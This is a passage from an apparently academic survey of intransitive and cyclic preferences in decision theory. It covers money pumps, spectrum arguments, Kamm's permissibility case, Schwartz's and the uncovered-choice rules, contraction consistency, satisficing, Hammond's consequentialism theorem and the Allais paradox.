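The bottom row shows where the cycle comes from. If each lunch had a score of its own, the differences between the scores would cancel out once Fred got back to the pizza. The taste figures do cancel out, but the money figures don't, because saving $4 at once counts for far more than losing $2 twice, even though Fred notices each $2 loss. Baumann calls this non-linearity. It differs from the familiar point that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, because a person for whom that is true can still have a score for every amount of money.

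Baumann concludes that a person can have cyclic preferences without being irrational if she cares about at least two things and her concern for one of them is non-linear in this way. But if someone cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, Baumann thinks the best explanation is some kind of irrationality.

An economist would tell Fred to score each lunch separately and then compare the scores. Baumann replies that a lunch has no absolute desirability, only desirability compared with another lunch. But standard utility functions don't measure absolute desirability either, and they still yield transitive rankings. Fred could measure every lunch against the same one. His real difficulty is choosing which one. The spaghetti comes first if he measures against the pizza, the saltimbocca if he measures against the spaghetti, and the pizza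 if he measures against the saltimbocca. Each choice gives him a transitive ranking, and nothing he cares about seems to favour one choice over the others.

A more serious worry is that ignoring $2 is only a rule of thumb. It saves Fred some thought and does little harm in a single purchase, but it fails over a long series of them. Baumann himself describes a shopper who wants a radio for $9.99, accepts one small upgrade after another, and ends up considering a stereo and television for $199.99. If what the shopper cares about is the money he will have left, he has made a mistake by his own standard. Fred may well have made the same mistake, in which case his cyclic ranking simply misdescribes what he wants.

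Andreou replies to this kind of explanation in *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality*. She accepts that people often use subjective responses, such as how comfortable something feels, as proxies for other things, and that these responses can produce cycles. But she argues that an ideally rational agent may care about the proxy itself. On this view, Fred may care about how expensive his lunch feels rather than the state of his wallet. That is possible, but it is a strange thing to care about. It is much less strange for the self-torturer to care about how the current feels, so he has a better defence against the charge of relying on a faulty rule of thumb.

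Some cycles involve neither tiny steps nor a habit of ignoring small sums. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, reports one of Thoma's, about three apartments that she can afford:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |

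She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. In each pair, the apartment she prefers is better in two of the three respects. Her preferences have the same structure as Condorcet's voting paradox, with size, view and commute in place of the voters. In the paradox, every voter has a transitive ranking, but majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

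She could probably remove the cycle by deciding how many square metres a shorter commute is worth, and how much the lake is worth. But if she has no such rates of exchange, she has no existing ranking that her three preferences fail to match. Another reading is that she has not made up her mind. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, argues that a cycle among an agent's top options can show that the agent has conflicting views about the options' value and cannot justify choosing any of them. Further thought may or may not resolve the conflict. Sandmann thinks the same agent could be both undecided and irrational, so he does not offer this as a defence against the charge of irrationality.

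Cycles also have a cost that Baumann acknowledges. Suppose a fair draw produces red, blue or green, and Fred can choose between two tickets for lunch:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | saltimbocca | spaghetti | pizza |
| 2 | spaghetti | pizza | saltimbocca |

Whatever the colour, Fred prefers what he would get from ticket 1. By a common dominance principle, he should therefore choose it, although both tickets offer the same three lunches with the same probabilities. A third ticket, which gives pizza on red, saltimbocca on blue and spaghetti on green, would dominate ticket 1, and ticket 2 would dominate the third. Baumann accepts that this is implausible and concludes that we must modify the dominance principle for agents with intransitive preferences, but he does not say how. The cyclic agent therefore loses a principle that looks almost as secure as transitivity. Andreou's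 principle is safer, because it applies to two options that differ in a single respect and doesn't rely on preferences between whole lunches.

### Whether "better than" can be cyclic

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue, more radically, that the relation "better than" is itself intransitive, so the cycle would exist even if nobody had cyclic preferences. Baumann summarises their spectrum arguments with an example about pain, which begins with three days of severe torture. A slightly less intense pain that lasts much longer is worse. Repeating this step enough times leads to a hangnail that lasts for a very long time. Each outcome in the series is worse than the one before it, but the hangnail seems better than the torture.

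This example resembles the self-torturer's, but the cycle is in the values of the outcomes, not in one man's attitudes. According to Temkin, it arises because the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on which two outcomes we compare. If two pains are almost equally intense, the longer one is worse, but if one is torture and the other a hangnail, the difference in duration may hardly count. If Temkin is right, a person who judged each pair correctly and always preferred the better outcome would have cyclic preferences as a result.

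If Temkin is right, choosing becomes harder for everyone. Andreou notes Temkin's worry that intransitivity may be so widespread that there is "no rational basis for choosing between virtually any alternatives". Rachels, however, thinks intransitivity can only be the exception.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks the logic of comparatives rules out any such cycle. "Better than" means something like "has more goodness than", just as "taller than" means "has more height than". If one outcome has more goodness than a second, and the second has more than a third, the first has more than the third. On this view, at least one judgement in the spectrum argument must be false. It could be one of the small trade-offs between intensity and duration, or it could be the last judgement, since none of us can really imagine a hangnail that lasts for such an enormously long time.

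Not every comparison works like height, however. Edward imagines a princess who has to choose between pairs of princes and always picks the one who would probably win a boxing match. Each pair has fought ten times, and A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A. "Would beat" is a legitimate comparison, but it doesn't compare amounts of a quantity. So the form of the word "better" doesn't show that goodness works like height. Broome's argument requires goodness to be a quantity that outcomes have more or less of, which Temkin denies.

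Temkin's explanation is open to the objection that "better" changes its meaning when the factors that count change from one pair to the next. If Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is heavier than Cat, and Cat is older than Ann, transitivity has not failed, because these are three different relations. Baumann thinks that Temkin's argument is vulnerable to this objection, and he avoids it in Fred's case by keeping the same standards for taste and money throughout. Temkin would have to explain why all his comparisons are about the same relation even though they depend on different factors. Perhaps he can, but his case for intransitivity is less secure than the case for tolerating some cyclic preferences.

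It is also unclear whether Broome's claim would show that the professor is irrational. Quinn accepted the claim about "better than" and still treated the self-torturer's preferences as cyclic. Andreou objects that this combination is hard to maintain. If "better" means "better at serving his preferences", and those preferences are cyclic, it isn't clear why it should be transitive, and if it means something else, its relevance to instrumental rationality is unclear. Baumann suggests that people can rationally prefer a worse option because they don't know that it is worse, but this is little help to the self-torturer, who can try out every setting. Still, Broome's claim shows that he is irrational only if we add that a rational, well-informed agent always prefers what is better in Broome's sense. That is a claim about what he should want, and a theory of instrumental rationality need not include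 it.

### Duties and permissions

Frances Kamm's case involves moral permissions. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you pass a collapsing building with someone trapped inside. In Muñoz's version, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, you can rescue the person only by sacrificing both arms. You can keep the promise, attempt the rescue, or do neither. Now consider these options two at a time:

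- Rescue or do nothing: either is permissible, because morality does not require you to give up your arms.
- Rescue or keep the promise: either is permissible, because saving a life justifies missing lunch.
- Keep the promise or do nothing: you must keep the promise.

So you may do nothing instead of rescuing, and you may rescue instead of keeping the promise, but you may not do nothing instead of keeping the promise. The relation "is a morally permissible alternative to" is therefore not transitive in this case, although Archer (2016), in *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem*, remarks that it at first seems obviously so. This failure of transitivity concerns permissibility, and it does not depend on vagueness, on differences too small to notice, or on any outcome being better than itself through a chain of comparisons.

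Strictly speaking, this is not yet a cycle, because two of the three comparisons are ties and keeping the promise is the only option that beats another. With all three options available, you may keep the promise or attempt the rescue, so you always have a permissible option.

Muñoz explains the pattern with two kinds of consideration. Reasons count in favour of an act, while prerogatives merely allow you not to do what you have most reason to do. An act is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. As an illustration, the reason to save a life could have a weight of 10, the reason to keep the promise 5, and the prerogative not to lose your arms 20. The prerogative then allows you to do nothing or keep the promise instead of saving the life, since 20 is more than 10. But it does not allow you to break the promise and do nothing, because you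 would not lose your arms by going to lunch, so nothing opposes the reason to keep the promise.

Muñoz calls the prerogative comparative because it depends on how much more one act would harm you than another. If doing nothing had a fixed prerogative of 20 whatever the alternative, you could use the danger of the building to excuse yourself from lunch. Kamm's own explanation is that the rescue is easier to justify, while you can be required to sacrifice more to keep the promise. Muñoz objects that this would excuse too much. Suppose you could save one or two people from the building, and would lose both arms either way. Saving only one seems wrong, but if saving a life carries a large justification of its own, you would be permitted to save one and leave the other to die.

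Some philosophers would rather keep transitivity. In *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, Portmore (2015) discusses a related case from Dale Dorsey. Gus may spend his inheritance on a car instead of using it to save ten people. Roy may assault Jerry if that is the only way to save ten people. But Stan may not assault Jerry to get the money for a car. Portmore finds it plausible that if one reason justifies acting against a second, and the second justifies acting against a third, then the first justifies acting against the third. The standard account of supererogatory acts, those that go beyond the call of duty, conflicts with this principle, and Portmore counts this against the account.

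Comparative harm alone does not explain Dorsey's case, because Stan would have to give up a whole car to respect Jerry's rights. Muñoz suggests that a permission to pursue your own interests may not extend to violating other people's rights. This also seems natural in Stan's case, since having to give up a car can excuse him from giving to charity without excusing an assault. We therefore have little reason to expect the relation between justifications to be transitive.

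Kamm's case can also produce a strict cycle of preferences. Suppose a woman would rather do nothing than lose her arms saving a life, would rather save the life than keep a lunch date, and would rather keep the date than break her promise just to do nothing. Morality allows her to act on each of these preferences when the two options are the only ones she has. When all three are available, doing nothing is wrong, and she prefers the rescue to the lunch, so she goes into the building. But if her friend had phoned to cancel lunch, she would have done nothing.

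Neither choice violates a duty, and she need not be confused about the value of anything. Still, a cancelled lunch does not change what the rescue would achieve or what she would sacrifice to carry it out. If she cared only about outcomes, it is hard to see why the cancellation should decide whether she saves a life, unless doing nothing counts as a different outcome when it breaks a promise.

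## Choosing when no option is best

The professor has three contracts to choose from, and for each one, he prefers one of the others. He still has to sign one or walk out. Decision theorists have proposed exact rules for such cases that use only preferences between pairs of options. By following such a rule, he can sign a contract without maximising, but adding a third contract can then change which of the other two the rule permits him to sign.

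### Optimal and maximal options

People use "best" for two different things. For a set S of available options:

- X is optimal in S if X ≿ Y for every Y in S, so the agent ranks X at least as high as everything else.
- X is maximal in S if there is no Y in S such that Y ≻ X, so she ranks nothing above X.

Every optimal option is maximal, because X ≿ Y rules out Y ≻ X. If the agent's preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal. With incomplete preferences, there may be maximal options but no optimal one.

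The economist Amartya Sen thinks the difference matters because choices are often unavoidable. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks. In the usual story the ass is indifferent, so both haystacks are optimal and it could have eaten either. Suppose instead that it cannot rank them. Neither haystack is then optimal, since the ass does not rank either at least as high as the other. Both are still maximal, and starving is worse than either. If the ass insists on an optimal option, it will starve even though it could have eaten by accepting a maximal one.

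Maximising, in the sense used so far, requires only a maximal option. This doesn't help the professor, whose cycle leaves him without even that.

### Schwartz's rule

Say that one option beats another if the professor prefers it. In the early 1970s Thomas Schwartz proposed a rule that looks for a group of options with two properties:

1. No option outside the group beats any option inside it.
2. No smaller non-empty group within it has the first property.

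The rule permits any option that belongs to such a group. If there are no cycles, each group contains a single unbeaten option, so the rule permits exactly the maximal options. If there is a cycle at the top, the rule permits every option in the cycle, so the professor may sign any of A, B and C. If the dean adds an assistant professorship at $4,000, which is worse than all three, the professor may not sign it.

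The rule is less helpful once bribes come into it. Let A− be contract A less a small payment to the dean. The professor's preferences are now

A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, with A ≻ A−, A− ≻ B and C ≻ A−.

We find the permitted group by starting with A and repeatedly adding any option that beats a member. C beats A, and B beats C, so both must be included. A and A− both beat B, so A− must be included too. Starting from any other option gives the same group of four, so the rule permits all of them, including A−.

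A− is in the group only because the professor prefers it to B. If the bribe were so large that he preferred B to A−, the rule would exclude A− and leave only A, B and C. But he would refuse to pay that much to swap B for A anyway. So the rule excludes only bribes he would never pay for this swap, which makes it a poor way to protect his money.

### The uncovered-choice rule

A better rule, the uncovered-choice rule, comes from work on tournaments and voting. Thoma traces it to a 1980 paper by Miller. The rule permits an option if and only if no available option covers it. An option Y covers X if Y beats X and also beats every available option that X beats.

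Here is what it does with the four outcomes:

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Does anything cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | No, because C does not beat B |
| A− | B | A, C | Yes: A beats A− and also beats B |
| B | C | A, A− | No, because neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | A, A− | B | No, because B beats neither A nor A− |

The rule permits A, B and C and excludes A−. Each of the four loses to another, so losing one comparison can't be enough to exclude an option. Thoma's reason for excluding A− is that A beats it and does at least as well as A− against B and C.

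This verdict assumes that C beats A−. A loses to C, so if A− beat C, A would no longer cover A−. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats the assumption as plausible rather than as part of the cycle, and it would be odd to prefer C to a full professorship but not to the same professorship with less money. The verdict also requires A to be available. If the only options are A−, B and C, the rule rightly permits all three, because paying a little to become a full professor isn't wasteful when there is no free way to become one. Whether the rule protects the professor from the dean therefore depends on whether he applies it to each swap or to the whole series.

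The rule permits at least one option from any finite set, because an option that beats the largest number of others cannot be covered. Any option that covered it would beat it as well as all of those others, which is one more than the largest number.

The uncovered-choice rule can exclude most of the self-torturer's settings. Suppose for simplicity that he prefers the higher of two settings when they are at most 100 apart, and the lower one when they are further apart. His preferences still contain Quinn's cycle, and Schwartz's rule permits every setting from 0 to 1,000, but the uncovered-choice rule permits only 0 to 200. Setting 201, for example, beats the settings from 101 to 200 and those above 301. Setting 0 beats 201 and all of those too, so it covers 201. The same reasoning excludes every higher setting. Setting 200 survives because it beats 100, which 0 does not. The cut-off depends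 on the invented figure of 100, and a real person's preferences would be messier, but the example supports Thoma's claim that preferences alone can exclude the torturous settings.

The uncovered-choice rule can also be more permissive than Schwartz's. If the professor is instead indifferent between A and C, while A still beats B and B still beats C, he can maximise by choosing A, because nothing beats it. Schwartz's rule then permits only A. The uncovered-choice rule also permits B, because A does not beat C, which B beats, and so A does not cover B. That seems too lax. He could avoid the problem by using the rule only when he has no maximal option. This restriction looks reasonable, since he needs a substitute for maximising because maximising is impossible, but it means that covering alone can't determine which options are acceptable.

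### How a third contract changes the verdict

Both rules permit B from {A, B, C}. From {A, B} they permit only A. This violates a condition called contraction consistency:

If an agent may choose X from a set of options T, she may also choose X from any subset of T that contains X.

The idea is that removing options she didn't take should not make her choice unacceptable. If B was good enough when A and C were also available, it is hard to see why it would become unacceptable when the dean removes C.

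No other rule can avoid the violation if the professor always signs the contract he prefers when there are only two, and may sign at least one when all three are available. If he may sign A, contraction consistency implies that he may also sign A from {A, C}, but there he signs only C. The same conflict arises with {A, B} if he may sign B, and with {B, C} if he may sign C. So an agent with a strict preference cycle must violate contraction consistency, refuse to choose, or sometimes choose against her preference between two options.

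Gustafsson once argued, like Davidson and colleagues, that the professor's preferences are irrational because they leave him no satisfactory choice among the three contracts, even if nobody takes a bribe. Levy (2014) objects in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this assumes the professor's preferences between pairs settle what he prefers when he faces all three, and notes that contraction consistency implies this assumption. Without contraction consistency, he might prefer C to A when those are the only contracts, but not when B is also available. He could then sign A and be satisfied. Gustafsson had answered a similar objection by saying that we can force the professor to choose. But as Levy says, this doesn't show that he will prefer one of the contracts he turned down.

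This works for a professor whose preference between A and C disappears when B becomes available. But he isn't a counterexample to maximising, because with all three contracts available he has a maximal option and takes it. The hard case is a professor who still prefers C to A when B is also available.

Baumann thinks this is the only kind of case there is. He is replying to Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1964 that someone with cyclic preferences must prefer one option from the whole collection, which would contradict one of the preferences in the cycle. Baumann answers that preference is a relation between two options, and that any three-way preference is based on pairwise ones. This removes the contradiction, but the professor still has all three preferences, so he can't escape dissatisfaction in the way Levy suggests. He can, however, distinguish choosing from preferring. Signing A under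 the uncovered-choice rule commits him only to thinking that A is acceptable in a set where every option loses to something, not to preferring A to C.

*Money-Pump Arguments* suggests that regretting whatever one chooses may itself be a sign of irrationality. That may be right, but unless he can do something about it, the regret is a drawback of having these preferences, not evidence that he chose badly from these contracts.

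### The last apple

Some ordinary choices also violate contraction consistency, though hardly anyone would call them irrational. In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken that same one, so she would choose it from the larger set of options but not from the smaller one.

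In another example, an acquaintance invites you to his home for tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If he offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you might go home, because you would have learned something about him from the extra option. You would then be choosing to go home when the set of options is larger, but not when it is smaller.

Sen also describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but won't rush to take it herself. The set of chairs is the same either way, but it matters to her who chooses. If she always leaves the best chair for someone else, however, her choices also depend on the set. She takes the second most comfortable chair when the best one is there, but leaves that same chair when it is the best one available.

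These examples do not directly excuse the professor, because in each of them the menu changes what an act amounts to or what the agent knows. Taking the last apple deprives other people of it, while taking one of two does not. Similarly, the woman in Kamm's case attempts the rescue only when doing nothing would break a promise. But putting C on the desk gives the professor no new information about B, and it does not make signing B any more polite or honest. B still has the same rank and salary, and the professor still prefers A to it.

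Adding C does change A's position. When A and B are the only contracts, A beats B and nothing beats A, so there is a clear objection to signing B. Once C is available, the professor can object to A in the same way, because C beats it. B is no better than before, but it is no longer the only contract that loses to another. A football league works the same way. If team A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all three finish level on wins. If the league expels C and cancels its results, A finishes first. B's place in the table depends on whether C is in the league, even though the table follows a sensible rule for summing up the results.

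So the professor has an excuse of his own, provided his cycle is reasonable. But the cycle makes him easier to influence. A dean who offers only A and B will fail to get him to sign B, but might succeed by adding C as a decoy. The uncovered-choice rule limits this influence, because no decoy can make A− permissible while A is available, as long as A beats everything that A− beats. Even so, the professor cares only about rank and salary, and a contract he never signs changes which rank and salary he gets.

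Contraction consistency adds little to the case against him unless there is an independent reason to accept it. The usual reason is that rational choices reflect a single ranking of the options that stays the same across menus. But this is very close to the disputed claim that rational agents maximise.

### Good enough, and what "non-maximising" can mean

Satisficing, the most familiar alternative to maximising, means looking for an option that is good enough and stopping there. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s. Satisficing does not require cyclic preferences. A colleague who cares only about pay and will sign any contract worth at least $5,400 may sign B at $5,500 even though she prefers C at $6,000. Her ranking is transitive and has a clear top, so she could maximise. If she stops because the likely gain from further searching doesn't justify the time and effort, she may be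 maximising once we count that time and effort. If C is already on offer and she signs B anyway, she is choosing an option she ranks below one she could have.

As long as her threshold stays fixed, she also satisfies contraction consistency. B is good enough whether or not C is available. Suppose that when nothing reaches the threshold she takes the best of what there is. Then, if u(X) is the salary in contract X and t is the threshold, her choices are exactly those of someone who maximises

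min(u(X), t).

When t = 5,400, B and C both score 5,400 and A scores 5,000. An observer who saw only her choices could take her for a maximiser with no interest in pay above $5,400.

The professor could satisfice too, but a fixed threshold would handle the bribe no better than Schwartz's rule does, because a small loss rarely makes a satisfactory outcome unsatisfactory. Suppose he accepts any post that leaves him with at least $4,900. If the dean takes $20, A− still leaves him with $4,980, so he can accept it.

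"Non-maximising" can therefore describe different kinds of agent. An agent who picks one of two options she cannot rank maximises but does not optimise. A satisficer settles for an option below the top of her own ranking, though her choices may fit a coarser ranking. The dinner guest looks like a non-maximiser if we consider only the apples, but Sen holds that the maximising approach, properly formulated, can accommodate a concern for how one chooses. The approach must then give up some regularities assumed in standard models, such as contraction consistency over apples.

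The professor who follows the uncovered-choice rule fails to maximise in a stronger sense. No fixed ranking of the contracts, complete or incomplete, makes his permitted choices the maximal ones in every set. His choices violate contraction consistency, which maximal options always satisfy because an option that nothing beats in a large set is also unbeaten in any smaller set that contains it. He can be described as a maximiser only if "B with C on the desk" and "B with only A on the desk" count as different options.

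## Consequentialism about choice and Hammond's theorem

A professor who follows the uncovered-choice rule lets a contract he will never sign affect which of the others he may sign. A theorem by the economist Peter Hammond, whose full version dates from 1988, seems to show that such a person cares about something besides outcomes. Roughly, if an agent's choices depend only on which outcomes he can achieve, and he treats every later choice as he would if it were his first, then he must choose from the top of a transitive ranking. The theorem's implications for the professor depend on what "consequentialism" means, and people in this debate use the word for three different things.

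### Three uses of one word

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the alternatives. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives the standard statement, on which a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. Other versions require only consequences that are good enough.

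Hammond's condition requires that if two decision trees make the same outcomes achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same outcomes in both. It does not specify which outcomes are good, or for whom. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) uses the theorem as a step towards a form of utilitarianism, but he also needs further assumptions about individual welfare.

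Other authors use "consequentialism" to mean separability, the condition that what is rational at a point in a tree depends only on what can still be reached from there. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports that the economist Mark Machina described consequentialism in Hammond's sense as essentially a dynamic version of separability. But separability is closer to another of Hammond's premises. His consequentialism compares one whole tree with another, while separability compares a point within a tree with a new tree that starts at that point, and an agent can satisfy either condition without the other.

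An egoist can satisfy Hammond's condition. Suppose a fund manager cares only about her own salary, and in every tree she accepts any path to the highest salary she can reach. She will then end up with the same salary in any two trees that contain the same salaries. She would also satisfy the condition if she wanted only to ruin her rivals.

A moral consequentialist can violate it. Suppose a rescuer believes that an act is right if and only if it saves at least half as many lives as the best available act. She can save ten people at one site, six at another or four at a third. If she chooses among all three at once, saving ten or six is right and saving four is wrong. Now suppose she reaches the site with ten people first, and can choose between the other two only after driving past it. Once she has driven past, saving four is right, because four is more than half of six. If driving past was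 acceptable, she can therefore end up saving only four without having acted wrongly. If driving past was unacceptable because it could lead to this, she can no longer save six without acting wrongly. In both cases the acceptable results differ from those of the single choice, although she judges every act only by the number of lives saved.

### What the theorem assumes

Hammond represents a decision problem as a tree with finitely many branching points. At some of them the agent chooses, at others chance decides with known probabilities, and every branch ends in an outcome. A behaviour norm is a choice rule for trees, which specifies the acceptable moves at each point where the agent has to choose. For any tree T, write F(T) for the set of outcomes that some series of moves would lead to, and Φ(T) for the set of outcomes that acceptable moves may lead to. If the tree contains chance, the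 members of both sets are lotteries. The premises are these:

- Consequentialism: if F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′).
- Consistency in subtrees: the acceptable moves at any point in a tree are the ones that would be acceptable if the tree began at that point.
- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every finite tree that one could build from the given outcomes.
- Non-emptiness: at every point where the agent has to choose, at least one move is acceptable.
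- Continuity, which Hammond needs only for expected utility: if a move stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach some limit, it is acceptable at the limit.

Consistency in subtrees is Hammond's version of separability. He includes non-emptiness in his definition of a behaviour norm, so this assumption is easy to overlook, but the proof depends on it.

Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* sorts the results by what the decision trees contain. If the trees contain only choices and outcomes, the premises other than continuity hold if and only if the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the outcomes and accepts any available outcome that ranks highest. This is the result that matters for the professor, and Hammond had a version of it by 1977. According to the abstract of the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*,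 an individual can extend a one-off choice of policy consistently to every dynamic problem if and only if his choices correspond to an ordering.

If the trees also contain chance nodes, the agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Hammond requires every probability in a tree to be positive. Otherwise independence would have to hold even for mixtures that give no weight to the two lotteries being compared. Such mixtures are identical, so the agent would have to be indifferent between any two lotteries.

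Adding continuity yields expected utility. To see why it is needed, suppose a lecturer always minimises her chance of dismissal and considers her chance of promotion only to break ties. This lexicographic ranking, of a kind Hammond uses as an example, is transitive and satisfies independence, but no utility function represents it. Suppose she can stay put, with a 50% chance of dismissal, or move to a department where she will be promoted unless she is dismissed. She stays if the chance of dismissal there is even slightly above 50%, but at exactly 50% only moving is acceptable, a jump that continuity rules out.

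Hammond also derives subjective probabilities for events whose chances are unknown. This requires further assumptions, such as that a prize has the same value in every state of the world.

### Why nothing is acceptable to a cyclic agent

In Hammond's framework, A ≻ B means that only A is acceptable when A and B are the only options. Suppose the professor's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and that A is acceptable when he can choose directly from {A, B, C}. The dean now rearranges the offer so that the professor can either sign B at once or wait and then choose between A and C.

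1. The same three contracts are achievable as before, so by consequentialism A must still be among the acceptable results.
2. He can reach A only by waiting and then signing it. So signing A must be acceptable at the later choice.
3. By consistency, what is acceptable at the later choice is what would be acceptable if he had started there, with only A and C on offer. But then only C is acceptable.

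So A was not acceptable from {A, B, C} after all. The dean can do the same with the other contracts:

| Suppose this is acceptable from {A, B, C} | The dean offers first | The later choice | Only this is acceptable later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A or C | C |
| B | C | A or B | A |
| C | A | B or C | B |

No contract is acceptable when all of them are available, which contradicts non-emptiness. The proof uses no probabilities, only two-step trees simple enough for the dean to set up in practice.

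The same reasoning applies to larger sets. For any set of options and any smaller set within it, we can build a tree in which the agent can either take one of the other options now or wait and choose from the smaller set. If X is in the smaller set and is acceptable from the larger one, it must also be acceptable from the smaller one. This is contraction consistency, which the professor's rule violates. Hammond's premises therefore give an argument for contraction consistency that doesn't assume a fixed ranking.

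The theorem also rules out intransitive preferences without a cycle. The coffee drinker is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. By contraction consistency, she may not take one lump when all three amounts are available, so two or three must be acceptable. If three is acceptable and she can either take one lump now or wait and choose between two and three, waiting must be acceptable. Once she has waited she may take either, so two is acceptable as well. If she can instead take three lumps now or wait and choose between one and two, waiting is acceptable because two is. Once she has waited she may take one lump, which contraction consistency ruled out. So she violates the premises too, although she can always maximise and seems perfectly sensible.

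If the professor treats each later choice as a fresh start, he violates Hammond's consequentialism. The easygoing professor does this, so the arrangement of the drawers affects which contract he gets. If he instead settles on a contract for each set of achievable contracts, plans a route to it and keeps to his plan, he satisfies Hammond's consequentialism but violates consistency. With A, B and C achievable, he signs A however the dean arranges them, even if this means turning down C at the end, but he would have signed C if he had started with only A and C.

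The claim that a cyclic agent may be rational and departs only from consequentialism is therefore ambiguous. It is true of the easygoing professor if "consequentialism" has Hammond's meaning, but it is true of the professor who keeps to his plan only if the word means separability. The theorem doesn't imply that either professor is irrational. Hammond concedes something similar in the paper on games, where he says that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality" and show only that its critics must explain how to make decisions in sequence.

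### Which premise to give up

Rejecting non-emptiness doesn't help the professor much, because he would then have to say that, given his preferences, nothing he can do with the three contracts is acceptable. Davidson and colleagues said the same about Mr. S. as a criticism. Walking out doesn't help either, because if he is free to leave, leaving is an option that belongs in the tree with the others.

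He might object that most of the trees in the unrestricted domain will never arise. Hammond answers that a complete theory should be able to handle hypothetical problems too. In any case, the proof against cycles needs only a few small trees, none of them far-fetched. The premise of an unrestricted domain is more vulnerable if an outcome includes how the agent reached it, because some of the required trees may then be impossible.

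It is also more vulnerable when other people are involved. If we change the professor's options, the dean may expect him to act differently and so change his own behaviour, which means we can't vary the tree and hold everything else fixed. Hammond credits this objection to Marco Mariotti and Pierpaolo Battigalli and follows Battigalli's suggestion of adding an exact copy of the player, who can bet on what the others will do but cannot affect what they receive. The copy faces an ordinary decision tree, so the theorem applies to him, and the original player has the same preferences.

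That leaves consequentialism and consistency. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, first published in 1991, examines Hammond's argument using the distinction between the extensive and normal forms of a decision problem. The extensive form is the tree with its separate choices, while in the normal form the agent selects one complete plan at the outset. Hammond's consequentialism requires the same results in both, but Levi denies that this follows from valuing acts by their consequences. When the dean offers B first, the professor can sign B or wait, but he cannot yet sign A. If he expects to sign C once he has waited, then waiting leads to C, and he cannot now choose "wait, then sign A". F(T) lists the outcomes of every plan he could in principle carry out, even those he knows he won't. So he can treat the two trees differently while caring only about the consequences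 of what he can do now.

This objection fits Levi's view of deliberation. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* argues that nobody can coherently deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time. At the first choice, the professor can predict his later signature, but he decides on it only when the time comes. The objection's weak point is that he is predicting his own free choice. No one will stop him from signing A later. A seems out of reach only because he will then prefer C and intends to act on that preference, so Levi's objection assumes that he should act on it.

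Hammond calls consistency "almost tautological". An agent who reaches a later choice faces only the rest of the tree, and Hammond thinks an earlier recommendation about that choice has no force unless we count keeping a resolution as part of the outcome. The first claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that the agent has no reason to consider how he got there. The professor can agree that only A and C remain and still think he should sign A because that was his plan. This may be a bad reason, but Hammond's remark doesn't show that it is.

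Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) clarifies the choice between the two premises by splitting Hammond's argument into separate conditions. One is that an agent should choose in a tree as she would if she could settle on a whole course of action at the start. McClennen calls this normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, and it corresponds to Hammond's consequentialism. Another is that at each point she should act on her preferences among the options still open to her. McClennen keeps the first and rejects the second, so his agents carry out their plans. Levi does the opposite. Both avoid Hammond's conclusion, and the theorem provides no way to decide between them.

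### The Allais preferences

One way to decide is to ask what an agent's choices are supposed to serve. Thoma takes this approach in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), using an example about risk that Maurice Allais published in 1953. A random draw from 100 tickets decides the prize:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
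| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the risky option in the second, where they have a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences are transitive, but they don't maximise expected utility. Set the utility of $0 at zero. Preferring the safe option in the first choice requires

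u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m), and so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m).

Preferring the risky option in the second choice requires 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m), which contradicts what the preference in the first choice requires. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, which implies that if two options have the same prize on some tickets, that prize shouldn't affect which option one prefers. The two choices differ only in the shared prize on tickets 1 to 89.

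Now suppose that Frieda, who has these preferences, learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89 before she has to choose. If it isn't, she faces the same decision in both problems, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Suppose she takes the certain million. In the second problem, this gives her an 11% chance of $1 million overall, which is not the option she would have picked at the outset. The order of events has changed what she ends up with, so she violates Hammond's consequentialism. If she took the gamble instead, she would end up in the first problem with an option she would not have picked at the outset. She could match her initial preferences in both problems only by choosing differently in two identical later decisions, which violates consistency.

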